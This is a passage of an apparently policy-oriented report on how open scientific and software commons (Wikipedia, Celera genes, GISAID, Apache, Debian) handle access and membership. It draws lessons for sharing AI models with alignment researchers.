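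Newcomers still had a formal right to help write the rules, but it also became harder to use. The community accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011 members were proposing only 16 a year. Newer editors' changes to existing policies were also more likely to be undone than those of long-standing editors.

Among 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those who had an edit undone in their first session had about 40 percent lower odds of staying than those who didn't, after adjustment for the year and how much they had edited. Having an edit undone by a tool seemed to discourage people further, although that estimate is very imprecise. Newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying. The messages may not explain all of this difference, because editors may write to people who seem promising, and people who stay longer have more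 time to receive a message.

Rejections were not random, so newcomers whose edits were undone may have been less able or less committed in ways the raters missed. The size of the decline is also hard to explain by these rejections alone. About 12 more well-meaning newcomers in every 100 had an edit undone in early 2007 than a year earlier. At the 2006 survival rate, a quarter of them would have stayed. Even if all of those left because of the rejection, survival would have fallen by only 3 percentage points, but it fell by almost 14. Deleted articles, impersonal warnings, more complicated rules and a shortage of easy topics may all have contributed. Halfaker and colleagues found that survival fell over time even after they accounted for rejection.

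The study is therefore better evidence that Wikipedia was losing useful newcomers than that any one control caused the loss. A forum or journal could copy its method by asking people to rate old submissions without seeing the dates or the original decisions. The ratings would show whether applicants had got worse or reviewers had become stricter.

### Access to mice, genes and cells

Alignment researchers need models and computing power much as biologists need laboratory mice and cell lines. Studies of how easier access to such materials affected biology are probably the closest available evidence on restricted use, the third of the five rights.

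In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted these mice had to obtain costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then needed only a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements didn't affect mice made by other methods, so those mice provided a comparison group.

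*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to the papers that introduced 2,171 kinds of mice, including 130 covered by the agreements. Biologists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. After the agreements took effect, papers on the newly available mice received 30 percent more citations a year than the comparison group's pattern would have predicted. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years and 43 percent after that.

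Newcomers accounted for most of the gain. Citations by senior authors who had not cited a given mouse before rose 38 percent, while citations by those who had rose 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. This is consistent with an upfront cost mainly deterring people who want to try something uncertain. A laboratory that already knows a mouse is useful will pay for it, but a laboratory with an odd idea from another field may not.

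In the journal version of the paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no reduction in the creation of new engineered mice, although the usual defence of restrictions is that people will create less if they must share their work freely. They also found that follow-on research explored more diverse directions.

The study's comparison group is fairly persuasive because, before the agreements, citations to the restricted mice followed much the same trend as citations to the most common unrestricted type. But some researchers may have switched from unrestricted mice to the newly available ones, which would raise citations to the newly available mice without any increase in research. The estimated 47 percent increase for Cre-lox also rests on only 28 kinds of mice.

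The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, provides evidence on shorter restrictions. A private company, Celera, published its own draft genome in 2001. Celera was the only source for 1,682 genes for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them and posted them freely under its sharing rules. Anyone could look at Celera's data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

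Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, found that by 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance, leaving Celera with less promising ones.

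Williams therefore also compared research on the same gene before and after it became freely available, and Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. The second comparison is especially useful because a gene's earlier publication record did not predict its release year. Overall, she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

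Researchers were soon publishing papers on the two groups of Celera genes at similar rates, but they still knew less about what the genes released later did. The results are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research. An embargo may do more harm than its length suggests, since researchers don't necessarily work faster afterwards to catch up.

Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have done useful work on other genes instead, in which case science as a whole lost less than 20 to 30 percent. Williams also stresses that she did not measure the total effect of Celera entering the race. After the company was founded, the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003. If competition made the whole genome available sooner, society may have gained even though the restrictions on individual genes did harm. A similar trade-off can arise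 when an AI company builds a model nobody else could afford and then limits its use. Comparing restricted access with free access to the same model leaves out the possibility that the model would not otherwise exist.

A later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications. It found, by contrast, that patents had on average no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation. Part of the difference may be that a patent application has to disclose the invention, whereas people had to accept Celera's conditions before they could see its data. The two studies also used different genes and methods. The 20 to 30 percent loss found in the Celera study should therefore not be applied to every restriction.

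The largest estimates come from a change that made materials both easier to obtain and more trustworthy. Biologists often shared cell lines informally, and some were mislabelled. A particularly vigorous line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of others, casting doubt on decades of cancer research. Biological resource centres verify the identity of materials, store them for the long term and distribute them to any qualified scientist.

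Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied three cell collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre of its kind. Two moved because their host institutions had funding problems, and the third because the scientist in charge changed jobs. Since the moves had little to do with demand for particular cells, a later rise in the cells' use could reasonably be attributed to the centre. Furman and Stern matched 108 papers that had introduced the transferred materials with 108 similar papers from the same journals. Citations to the first group rose by 57 to 135 percent, depending on the method.

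Papers linked to the centre received more than three times as many citations overall as the matched papers, but this gap could be misleading if the materials chosen were already popular. Furman and Stern therefore compared each paper's citations before and after the transfer. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations rose by 70 percent for papers in leading journals and 116 percent for those in lesser-known ones. Independent checking may have helped the lesser-known papers more because readers had more reason to doubt their results.

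The study measures what happened when scientists no longer had to depend on a small collection to supply these materials and confirm their identity. The materials were already publicly available before the move, so the study doesn't measure the effect of opening something that was closed. For alignment research, the study suggests that a company's promise to share a model on request might achieve much less than giving tested copies to an independent body that serves everyone on the same terms.

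Citations are an imperfect record of use in all this research. The American Type Culture Collection lists the relevant paper alongside each material, so users may have become more likely to cite the paper even if they were no more likely to order the material. Dorantes Gilardi et al. (2025), in *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies*, found that on average 41 percent of the articles that used a biobank, a store of human samples and associated data, cited none of its main papers. They also found that biobanks more open to outside researchers had greater impact, but this is a correlation, and success may make it easier for a biobank to be open.

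### Sharing during the work or afterwards

A project that is open to outsiders must still decide when participants should see one another's results. Zollman's simulations suggested that researchers who share everything immediately can abandon a good idea too early, although later work found that this happens only under fairly narrow conditions. In *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested a similar choice in a programming contest on a computational biology problem.

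The researchers divided 733 participants in a contest with $18,000 in prizes into matched groups. Some groups could see and reuse others' solutions during the contest, while the rest could do so only at the end. Because the researchers set these rules themselves, the study avoids the main weakness of most natural experiments, in which the people being studied may influence when access changes.

Early sharing led participants to improve solutions that already worked. Scores rose steadily and eventually clustered near the best score, but people tried fewer approaches. Sharing at the end attracted more entrants, more effort and a wider range of ideas, but participants also spent considerable effort on weaker methods. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation that lists the trial in its database, suggests sharing early when an effective solution is already known and later when none exists.

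By that advice, a group searching for a new way to detect deception in models might let several teams work separately for a few months, while a group improving an existing test would do better to share each version. But participants in the contest could see from a score which solution was best, and much alignment research has no such score. Where success is harder to measure, early sharing might spread a popular method faster than a good one. The contest was also a single event with cash prizes, which may have made people especially reluctant to put in effort that rivals could copy.

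### Secrecy and severed contact in wartime

Two economic studies of the world wars examine much more severe closure. During the Second World War, the US patent office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. Inventors could not publish their inventions or apply for patents abroad. Officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

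The economist Daniel Gross found that companies subject to secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also limited commercial use of the inventions and hindered later work that might have built on them. But they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, and Gross's study is one of the few to examine this intended effect of secrecy. It doesn't establish whether an enemy would otherwise have used the inventions. Officials also chose the inventions for their military importance, so these might have developed differently from ordinary ones even without secrecy.

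The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries, and Allied scientists then boycotted scientists from the defeated powers for several years. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared researchers who had relied heavily on leading foreign work with those who had relied on leading work from their own side. The first group afterwards published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations. The war also disrupted science in other ways, such as conscription and lost funding, and the comparison isolates the effect of lost contact only if those disruptions affected both groups about equally.

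This case concerns the right to read, which most other studies here barely address. It suggests that even capable scientists with their own laboratories and colleagues depend on seeing the best outside work. Alignment researchers inside a closed company would probably lose less than scientists did in 1914, because they can still read what everyone else publishes. Outsiders who cannot read the company's findings are worse off.

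### Misuse too rare to appear in the data

Most of these studies find that closure reduces later work, at least in the settings they cover. They measure activity that the researchers treat as useful, such as edits that were not reverted, citations and diagnostic tests, and none of them counts people harmed by misuse.

For dual-use research, some of that activity may be harmful. If easier access to a method for removing a model's safeguards led to 30 percent more follow-on papers, some might describe better defences and others better attacks, but a citation count would combine them. Researchers could partly address this by having experts classify later papers by likely use, but this would miss people who misuse a method in secret and don't publish.

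Even a study that looks for rare disasters may not contain any. Suppose one release in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, independently of the others. A study of 1,682 releases, the number of Celera genes, would have an 85 percent chance of containing no catastrophe. If researchers found none, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the risk per release was below about 1 in 560. That limit would not be reassuring if the worst outcome were a pandemic rather than a wasted grant.

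The materials in these studies were also unusually safe. Mice and tumour cell samples are of little use to a malicious person, and a government is unlikely to open access to a dangerous pathogen as an experiment. These studies therefore can't be used to estimate the risk from the small share of findings that might enable mass harm.

The studies can still help with decisions about those findings by estimating how much useful research closure prevents. Suppose that restricting a result would prevent 25 percent of the useful work that would otherwise follow from it. If publication has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, restriction is worthwhile only if it would prevent the disaster and the disaster's harm would be more than 2,500 times the value of all that work. A community might believe this of instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, but it would be much harder to believe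 of most papers on interpreting language models. A general rule that restricted both would prevent a great deal of research to guard against a few dangerous results.

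## Case studies of shared scientific data and other knowledge commons

Case studies follow a whole community, including its leaders and quarrels. They therefore reveal more than natural experiments do about who judges and who governs, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. The largest organised collection uses the Governing Knowledge Commons framework, which the law professors Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg developed from Ostrom's research on natural resources.

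The framework is a list of questions that researchers answer in every case study. In Strandburg and colleagues' description, a researcher begins with the background, such as whether patents or copyright would normally cover the material. Questions about resources and community cover what people pool, who belongs, what roles they have, and how open the commons is to each kind of member and to the public. Questions about governance cover who makes decisions, how the community selects them, what it requires of contributors, and how it settles conflicts and punishes violations. The researcher then records outcomes, including benefits to members and outsiders and any harm the commons does.

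Members of a knowledge commons have to create the resource they share, unlike villagers who fish an existing lake, and they usually come together because of a shared interest or skill. Changing who may join therefore changes what the community will know. A forum that admits only machine-learning engineers will produce different alignment research from one that also admits philosophers and lawyers, even if both apply the same standard of quality.

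### What 26 cases have in common

*Governing Knowledge Commons* (Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg, 2014) collects 11 case studies, on subjects from the Human Genome Project to nineteenth-century newspaper editors. The same editors' 2017 book on medicine adds 15 more. They find that such commons are mostly open but usually have some limits. They don't say how many of the 26 restrict contributors, content or use.

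The cases show that knowledge commons can limit different rights. Galaxy Zoo, a project that sorts photographs of galaxies by shape, lets any volunteer contribute, while professional astronomers decide which questions to ask and how to analyse the answers. Roller derby skaters keep a public register of their stage names, and the main restriction is that a new name must not be too similar to an existing one.

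Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison reviewed both collections in *Governing Knowledge Commons: An Appraisal*, the closing chapter of the 2017 book. They found that free-riding, the problem at the centre of Ostrom's boundary principle, was only one of many obstacles. Medical researchers also had to agree on data formats, divide credit and funding, and reconcile specialists and patients who wanted different things. Many of the rules therefore exist to organise work among people who already want to cooperate.

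The second collection also changed the editors' minds about leadership. The 2014 cases had suggested that informal rule by a trusted leader was often critical. This was true in some of the medical cases, but in others formal rules or existing customs served the same purpose, or somebody supplied infrastructure that made sharing easier. Governments also played a much larger part than in the first book. The editors consider the cases too diverse to support firm conclusions or strong policy advice.

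### The human genome, from daily release to permits

In the early 1990s, American funders let genome researchers keep new data private for up to six months. In February 1996, the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to release every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably within 24 hours. They also agreed to publish finished sequences immediately and aim to put the whole genome in the public domain. Under these Bermuda principles, anyone could read and use the data, including companies, but contributing stayed closed because a few large centres did most of the sequencing. These centres announced in advance which regions they would cover, to avoid duplicating each other's work.

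The open access rule mainly protected the data against private capture. Public disclosure made it harder for anyone, including the project's own laboratories, to patent the raw sequence, and no centre could exploit a long private head start on the interesting genes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, enforced the rule through their grants, so a centre that disliked it could complain only to its funder. The losses in the Celera study suggest that the rule was worth having.

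The arrangement did not protect the centres' credit for their work, and they feared that other people would analyse their data and publish first. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, funders and scientists agreed that users should let the producers publish the first overall analysis, but this relied on courtesy. Some later projects let others study the data at once but reserved publication for the producers for nine months or a year. NIH abandoned that approach in its 2014 policy. It can now hold new human data for up to six months, the delay permitted before the limit was cut to a day, and then release them with no restriction on who publishes.

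By then the more serious problem was privacy. The project's reference genome came from a few anonymous donors, but researchers had begun to compare the DNA of thousands of patients with their medical records. In 2006 NIH announced dbGaP, a tiered-access database for such studies. Anyone could see a study's description and summary results. To see individual records, a researcher had to apply to a data access committee of government staff, which checked whether the proposed use fit the donors' consent. Some donors, for instance, allowed research only on their own disease.

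The applicant must be a senior researcher, and an official of their institution must co-sign and accept responsibility for the data. This gives NIH someone to hold accountable, but it excludes capable people who work independently, as quite a few alignment researchers do. Rejected applicants can revise their proposals and reapply.

In 2008 a team of geneticists showed that anyone with a person's DNA profile could use a study's summary statistics to tell whether that person had taken part. NIH restricted access to the summaries within weeks. It made most of them public again only ten years later, after concluding that the risk was low for most studies. One would expect this quick restriction and slow reopening if administrators respond mainly to visible failures.

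In April 2025 NIH stopped giving controlled data to institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule depends on where the institution is, so a Chinese citizen at an American university isn't excluded, but a childhood cancer researcher in Shanghai is ineligible however good the proposal is. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month restricts the transfer of genomic data on more than 100 Americans to those countries. China also controls access to human data. *Database resources of the National Genomics Data Center* describes a controlled Chinese archive for such data and an open one for non-human sequences.

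NIH first controlled access to data to keep its promises to donors, and later used the same controls for national security. It could add the second purpose easily because it already had application forms, institutional signatures and records of who held which data. An alignment body that sets up a similar system to share a model safely should expect its host government to find other uses for it.

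### A rare-disease consortium inside a larger network

Urea cycle disorders are eight inherited conditions in which the body can't dispose of ammonia properly, so it builds up and can damage the brain. Together they affect roughly 1 in 35,000 newborns, or about 100 a year in the United States. If 13 hospitals shared these patients equally, each would see about one new case of each disorder a year, too few for any hospital to learn much alone.

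The Urea Cycle Disorders Consortium pools its members' patients and data. It was an original member of the NIH-funded Rare Diseases Clinical Research Network, so it is a commons nested in a larger one. The network provides a shared data centre and requires consortia to work with patient groups. Within those limits, each consortium runs its own studies. Ostrom recommended nesting because it lets people with local knowledge make the detailed rules while a larger body handles the matters they share.

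The consortium restricts membership to control the quality of its data. Data from sixteen hospitals are useful only if all of them examine patients in the same way, so a clinic has to adopt the common protocol before its records can enter the pool. Patient groups also help keep researchers' career interests from dominating the consortium, since families care more about treatments than about who is first author.

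The consortium grew with this boundary in place. According to the Rare Diseases Clinical Research Network's *Consortium Spotlight* (2021), it expanded from five sites to 16 academic centres in the United States, Canada and Europe, with 38 faculty investigators. But the handling of appeals against rejection was probably a weak point. The 2017 appraisal found that trusted leaders were central to the similar consortia it covered. Relying on such leaders works well for people they know, but a clinic they turned away would presumably have had to appeal to the same leaders.

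Nesting also leaves the inner commons dependent on the outer one. The Urea Cycle Disorders Consortium's *Website Policies* now describe it as a previously funded group of the network. NIH makes these awards for fixed terms and consortia have to compete again, so losing the funding needn't mean that the consortium failed. Still, a community can govern itself for almost two decades and then lose its main support through a decision its members don't make. Alignment programmes that rely on one large donor face much the same risk.

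### How GISAID persuaded countries to share

The Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data (GISAID) is the most instructive of the three cases because its rules on access solved a serious problem and then caused another. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017) is the main account of its early years and draws on more than 20 interviews.

Before GISAID, flu researchers had two unsatisfactory ways to share genetic sequences. A US database at Los Alamos kept H5N1 bird flu sequences in a password-protected section, which outsiders saw as a club. The Italian veterinary scientist Ilaria Capua refused an invitation to join in 2006 and put her sequence in GenBank, a public archive that anyone can use anonymously. But GenBank didn't suit scientists who feared that better-equipped laboratories would publish first, or governments that feared paying high prices for vaccines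 made from their own viruses. Indonesia, which then had the most human cases of H5N1, stopped sharing samples in December 2006.

GISAID opened in 2008 with a compromise on access. Anyone may register, scientist or not, but they must prove who they are and accept an agreement. Users must credit the laboratories that supplied the data, make their best efforts to collaborate with them, and not pass the data to anyone who hasn't registered. They may develop commercial products but can't place restrictions on the data. Contributors keep whatever rights they had. Membership is therefore open very widely, and the access rules mainly govern what people do once they have joined. The rules are meant to protect contributors from exploitation, which is closer to capture than to the other two concerns, although identifying users could also help with biosecurity.

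Indonesia resumed sharing H5N1 data through GISAID in 2008. In March 2013, China posted the first sequences of the new H7N9 flu on the day it reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), and companies began work on vaccines within days. By October 2016, 93 percent of GISAID's sequences from viruses collected in the previous six months had come directly from contributors, compared with only about 40 percent of its whole collection. The rest came from open archives. This suggests GISAID was particularly good at attracting new data, which matter most in an outbreak.

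Enforcing the agreement took personal intervention. When Novartis and its partners started on an H7N9 vaccine without involving the Chinese scientists, GISAID's founder, the former studio executive Peter Bogner, brokered a collaboration. He also helped settle a dispute over which of two papers on the virus would appear first. These were successful appeals in a sense, but they went to a well-connected person and followed no written procedure. GISAID said in 2016 that it had revoked access for about 0.16 percent of active users. With around 6,500 users, that is about ten people.

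Elbe and Buckland-Merrett judge GISAID very favourably, but their interviewees included people who had created it, and many of their facts about its conduct come from correspondence with it. They warn that nobody knows how many sequences countries still withhold. GISAID had also already been through a serious dispute over control. Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy* reported a legal battle between GISAID and its Swiss partner, after which the database moved to Germany. Contributors still owned their data, so GISAID could move the collection with their consent.

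### What went wrong during and after the pandemic

COVID-19 turned GISAID into an essential service. *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) reports complaints from a dozen scientists about an opaque application process, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. One of them, the software developer Angie Hinrichs, asked for an automatic data feed in December 2020. Instead, she lost access to two convenient files and had to download sequences 10,000 at a time from a collection of more than 700,000. Many of the critics withheld their names for fear of losing access.

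That fear makes it hard to judge how common the problem was. If users think they will lose access to data by complaining, the number of public complaints is a poor measure of how many people have one. Interviews with satisfied users, or with people whom GISAID recommends, won't correct this.

In March 2023 GISAID suspended a group of researchers who had used Chinese data from the Wuhan market to study the origin of the pandemic. GISAID (2023) told them it was investigating complaints that they had broken the access agreement. It lifted the suspension about a day later as a "show of goodwill," according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025). GISAID had imposed the penalty before it finished investigating.

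The largest dispute concerned automatic feeds to public websites that track new variants. On 1 October 2025 GISAID ended the feed to Nextstrain, which had used it since early 2020 to show how coronavirus strains were related. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, report that GISAID blamed limited resources and low demand for some of Nextstrain's data packages. They reply that those packages were a by-product of work meant for the website. Nextstrain (2025) counted more than 36,000 visitors to the website between March and September that year. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself, but the developers refused because they change the software constantly and want to keep their analyses separate from other people's.

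GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) describes four terminated feeds and stresses that all four users kept ordinary access.

| Feed | GISAID's reason for ending it | The developers' position, where known |
|---|---|---|
| An evolutionary biologist | Shared data and login details with people who had not accepted the terms | – |
| Outbreak.info, a variant dashboard | Kept downloading data while leaving the site out of date | Appealed to GISAID's Compliance Board and lost |
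| CoV-Spectrum, a variant dashboard | Let anonymous users retrieve data on over 17 million viruses | Denied that its site allowed this kind of bulk download |
| Nextstrain | Few people downloaded its regional data packages | The public website was the main purpose |

The cases differ in strength. In a letter about the second, GISAID (2026) makes a specific, checkable claim that access logs show 37 days of downloads without an update to the site. The third involves the rule against passing on data, the promise that persuaded countries to contribute. GISAID sent the developer examples of records that anyone could reconstruct (GISAID, 2026), and if those examples are accurate, it had good reason to act. In the Nextstrain case, GISAID doesn't accuse the developers of breaking any rule. It withdrew a service that it had provided at its own discretion.

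GISAID says that it treats all users equally, and the basic agreement may well do so. But public health tools depended on the feeds, which GISAID arranged separately with particular developers. The appeals process was also weak. The Compliance Board heard the one appeal that GISAID describes, and by GISAID's own account, members of that board had helped guide GISAID's audits. Someone who loses an appeal there cannot take it to an independent body.

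By February 2026, Bedford and Neher assumed that GISAID's SARS-CoV-2 data feed would not return (*Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, 2026). They and people from three other projects published a joint reply disputing GISAID's account. Nextstrain still tracks the virus with data from open archives, but many countries submit mainly to GISAID, so Nextstrain's global coverage has gaps.

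### Why rivals haven't replaced it

The alternative to GISAID is the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), a long-standing partnership of American, European and Japanese archives that includes GenBank. Anyone can use its data without registering and combine them freely with other material. *Harmonize rules for digital sequence information benefit-sharing across UN frameworks* points out that, under its own agreement, GISAID cannot merge its collection with these archives, which hinders vaccine research that draws on many kinds of virus. But *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* notes that open archives work only if data producers are comfortable using them.

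Many coronavirus sequences are shared only through GISAID and not in open archives. By GISAID's own count, the average country shares 90 percent of its sequences only there (*The average Nation shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 genetic sequence data*, 2026). The total was 17.6 million sequences in January 2026. An average across countries can give Niger, with 415 sequences, as much weight as a country with millions, so the open archives hold more than the 90 percent figure suggests. *Mobilisation and analyses of publicly available SARS-CoV-2 data for pandemic responses* puts them at about 6.5 million genomes when GISAID had about 15 million, with an unknown overlap.

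Some critics of GISAID don't want complete openness. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* criticizes GISAID's management as unaccountable, but also faults the open archives for anonymous downloads and a near-total lack of governance. It argues for access that is open but traceable, under its own set of principles. Pathoplexus, a newer database, compromises differently by letting contributors restrict others from publishing on their data for up to a year, after which the data become fully open. In September 2026 it covered 15 viruses, including Ebola, measles and mpox, but not influenza or the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 (Pathoplexus, 2026).

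Contributors can leave GISAID more easily than users can. A laboratory keeps the right to send its sequences elsewhere as well, but a scientist who needs data from 200 countries can't make them all move their data to another database. This helps explain why GISAID has been attentive to contributors and, by many accounts, high-handed with users. An alignment body that shares companies' models with outside researchers would also be tempted to favor the companies, because a company can withdraw its model, while the researchers usually can't get the same access elsewhere. Users would gain some of the power that contributors already have if the body put its grounds for ending access in writing, gave notice before ending it, and allowed appeals to someone who took no part in the decision.

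Governments may eventually set such terms for virus data. WHO members are negotiating rules under which countries would share dangerous pathogens and their sequences in return for access to vaccines. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing African and European proposals. Both include existing databases and binding contracts, but they differ on where data should be stored and when users begin to owe something in return. Negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

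### Problems with learning from cases

Researchers tend to choose cases that interest them, and a commons usually has to last for a while before it attracts interest. This can make a widespread rule look like a useful one. Suppose 100 communities start, 80 of them limit who can contribute, and a quarter of each kind survive. A book about the survivors would cover 20 communities with limits and 5 without. Readers might conclude that limits help a commons last, although both kinds survived at the same rate. Correcting this mistake requires evidence about failed communities, which leave few records and few people to interview.

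A study's findings also depend on when it was done. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett assessed GISAID around its tenth anniversary and judged it a success. Researchers who began a study in 2021 would have heard from frightened users, and those who began in 2026 would have started with the lost feeds. Similarly, Strandburg and colleagues acknowledge that none of their medical cases had existed long enough to show how its rules would change as it matured.

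It is also unclear what counts as success. In the 2014 book, the legal scholar Daniel Cole points out that most people accept long-term survival as the goal for a fishery or forest, but are likely to disagree much more about the goal for knowledge. GISAID has survived very well and is still the largest collection of its kind, but independent scientists were less able to use it to monitor a virus in 2026 than in 2021.

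Few of these cases have a proper comparison. GISAID and the open archives hold similar material under different rules, but countries choose between them, so those that prefer GISAID may differ in other ways. Indonesia is better evidence because the same country refused one arrangement and later accepted another. But Bogner's personal diplomacy may have mattered as much as the rules, since he had persuaded Indonesia's health minister to put an important group of H5N1 sequences in GenBank in 2006, before GISAID had a database or an agreement.

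The rare-disease network allows a fairer test because its many consortia share a funder and data centre but have different members and leaders. In *The Rare Disease Clinical Research Network as a Nested Commons*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Cui (2014) present their study of the urea cycle consortium as a source of hypotheses for such comparisons. A researcher could, for example, compare how each consortium admits new hospitals with how many patients it enrols and how many treatments it tests.

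## How open-source projects and foundations admit people

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read the code, copy it and change their own copy, but only a small group can change the official version. Outsiders send this group a patch or, on sites such as GitHub, a "pull request", and a member accepts or declines it. People who dislike a project's decisions can use its code to start a rival version, known as a fork, which is an option GISAID's users don't have. But a fork starts without the project's name, users or reviewers, so most people who want influence try to gain it within the existing project.

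### Apache's ladder

The Apache Software Foundation (ASF) is an American charity that hosts the Apache web server and many other projects. *The ASF contributor ladder* and *how it works* describe the steps by which a user of ASF software can come to help govern the foundation.

| Step | Who admits them | New rights |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Nobody; anyone may start | Report bugs, propose changes, join public discussion |
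| Committer | The project's management committee, by invitation | Change the official code directly |
| Management committee member | The existing committee, by invitation | Vote on releases and on new committers |
| Foundation member | Existing members, by nomination and election | Elect the nine-person board, stand for it, propose new projects |

Contributors don't have to pass a test, because a bad patch only takes up some of a reviewer's time unless a committer accepts it. By the time a committee considers inviting someone to become a committer, it has seen their work and often how they behave in a disagreement, which is better evidence than most application forms provide. Some projects let committers change the code first and review the changes afterwards, while others make them wait for approval.

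The board can dissolve a project's committee but leaves technical decisions to it. Committees normally go ahead with a proposal if a few people are in favour and nobody objects. A committee member who objects must give detailed reasons or propose an alternative. This should discourage some mistaken vetoes, which are a serious drawback of unanimity rules.

Apache conducts most of its business in public, but its committees vote on candidates in private. Privacy spares candidates embarrassment and lets committee members be frank. However, candidates who are passed over may never find out that they were considered, and outsiders can't count such cases. Criteria also vary greatly between projects, so a disappointed contributor can't easily tell whether they fell short of a standard or met an unfriendly committee.

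### Debian's checks on identity and skill

Debian is a volunteer project that assembles thousands of programs into a complete operating system. Its developers can upload software that goes out to every user. Because one malicious member could do great harm, Debian demands more proof than Apache does.

An applicant first contributes for a while without being a member. Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* says they then need an advocate, an existing developer who vouches for them, has worked with them in recent months and believes they can contribute successfully. Debian's *Advocating a prospective member* advises advocates to ask themselves whether they want to see the person in Debian.

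Applicants must also prove who they are. Debian's *Applicant's Checklist* requires a cryptographic key signed by at least two developers, who normally sign it after meeting the applicant and looking at a passport or similar document. An application manager then examines applicants on philosophy and procedures, asking them to explain their view of free software and apply Debian's rules to concrete situations. In the tasks and skills part, they show that they can do the work they want to take on. Debian concedes that the process is "very strict and thorough" and takes a long time.

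*Managing the Boundary of an 'Open' Project*, by the organisational scholars Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro, traces these rules partly to a fear of "trojans", people who join a project to plant a back door. O'Mahony and Ferraro mapped which developers had met face to face between 1997 and 2001 and compared this with who became a gatekeeper for new members. Developers who did more work, and more important work, were more likely to become gatekeepers, but so were those more central in the network of face-to-face meetings.

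O'Mahony and Ferraro found in *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* that Debian's members gave their leaders formal authority but limited it democratically. Members then kept revising their idea of what that authority should cover, and settled on a broader one than they had originally designed.

Identity checks that depend on meetings disadvantage people who live far from any developer, and well-connected gatekeepers may not notice. O'Mahony and Ferraro's work explains where the rules came from, but it can't show how many attackers they have deterred. A signed key is weak evidence of good intentions, because a malicious applicant can have a genuine passport.

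### Individual members or paying companies

Companies pay many of the people who write open-source software, and could use them to take control of a project. The Apache Software Foundation guards against this by admitting only individuals, and says a person's role doesn't depend on their employer. The foundation pays nobody to write code, though companies may pay committers to do so. *The Apache Way* (2020), a presentation, states that "you cannot buy a seat on our board." A company can therefore gain influence only through employees who each earn it.

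New projects also go through an Incubator, which considers, before promoting a project, whether it can attract committers with different employers. A company that employs all of a project's committers can withdraw them all at once.

The Linux Foundation is a trade association that supports the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and employs its creator, Linus Torvalds. Companies join by paying, and those that pay more get more seats on the board. In 2016, Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board* reported that nine platinum members paid $500,000 a year, gold members $100,000 and silver members up to $20,000. Platinum companies had ten seats, gold companies three and silver companies one, according to Softpedia's *The Linux Foundation No Longer Allows Community Representation*. A 2018 participation agreement from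 KernelCI, a project that tests the kernel, lists much the same fees.

Individuals who paid $99 a year used to elect two of the Linux Foundation's directors. The foundation ended this in January 2016 without an official announcement, as Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* noted. Shortly before, Karen Sandler had announced that she would stand for one of the seats. The organisation she led had supported a lawsuit that accused the software company VMware of violating Linux's licence. The timing doesn't show that the foundation made the change to keep her off the board.

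Platinum companies kept their 10 seats when the board shrank from 16 to 14. They already had a majority, so the two elected directors could never have outvoted them. But individual members lost the only directors who answered to them and could ask awkward questions on their behalf.

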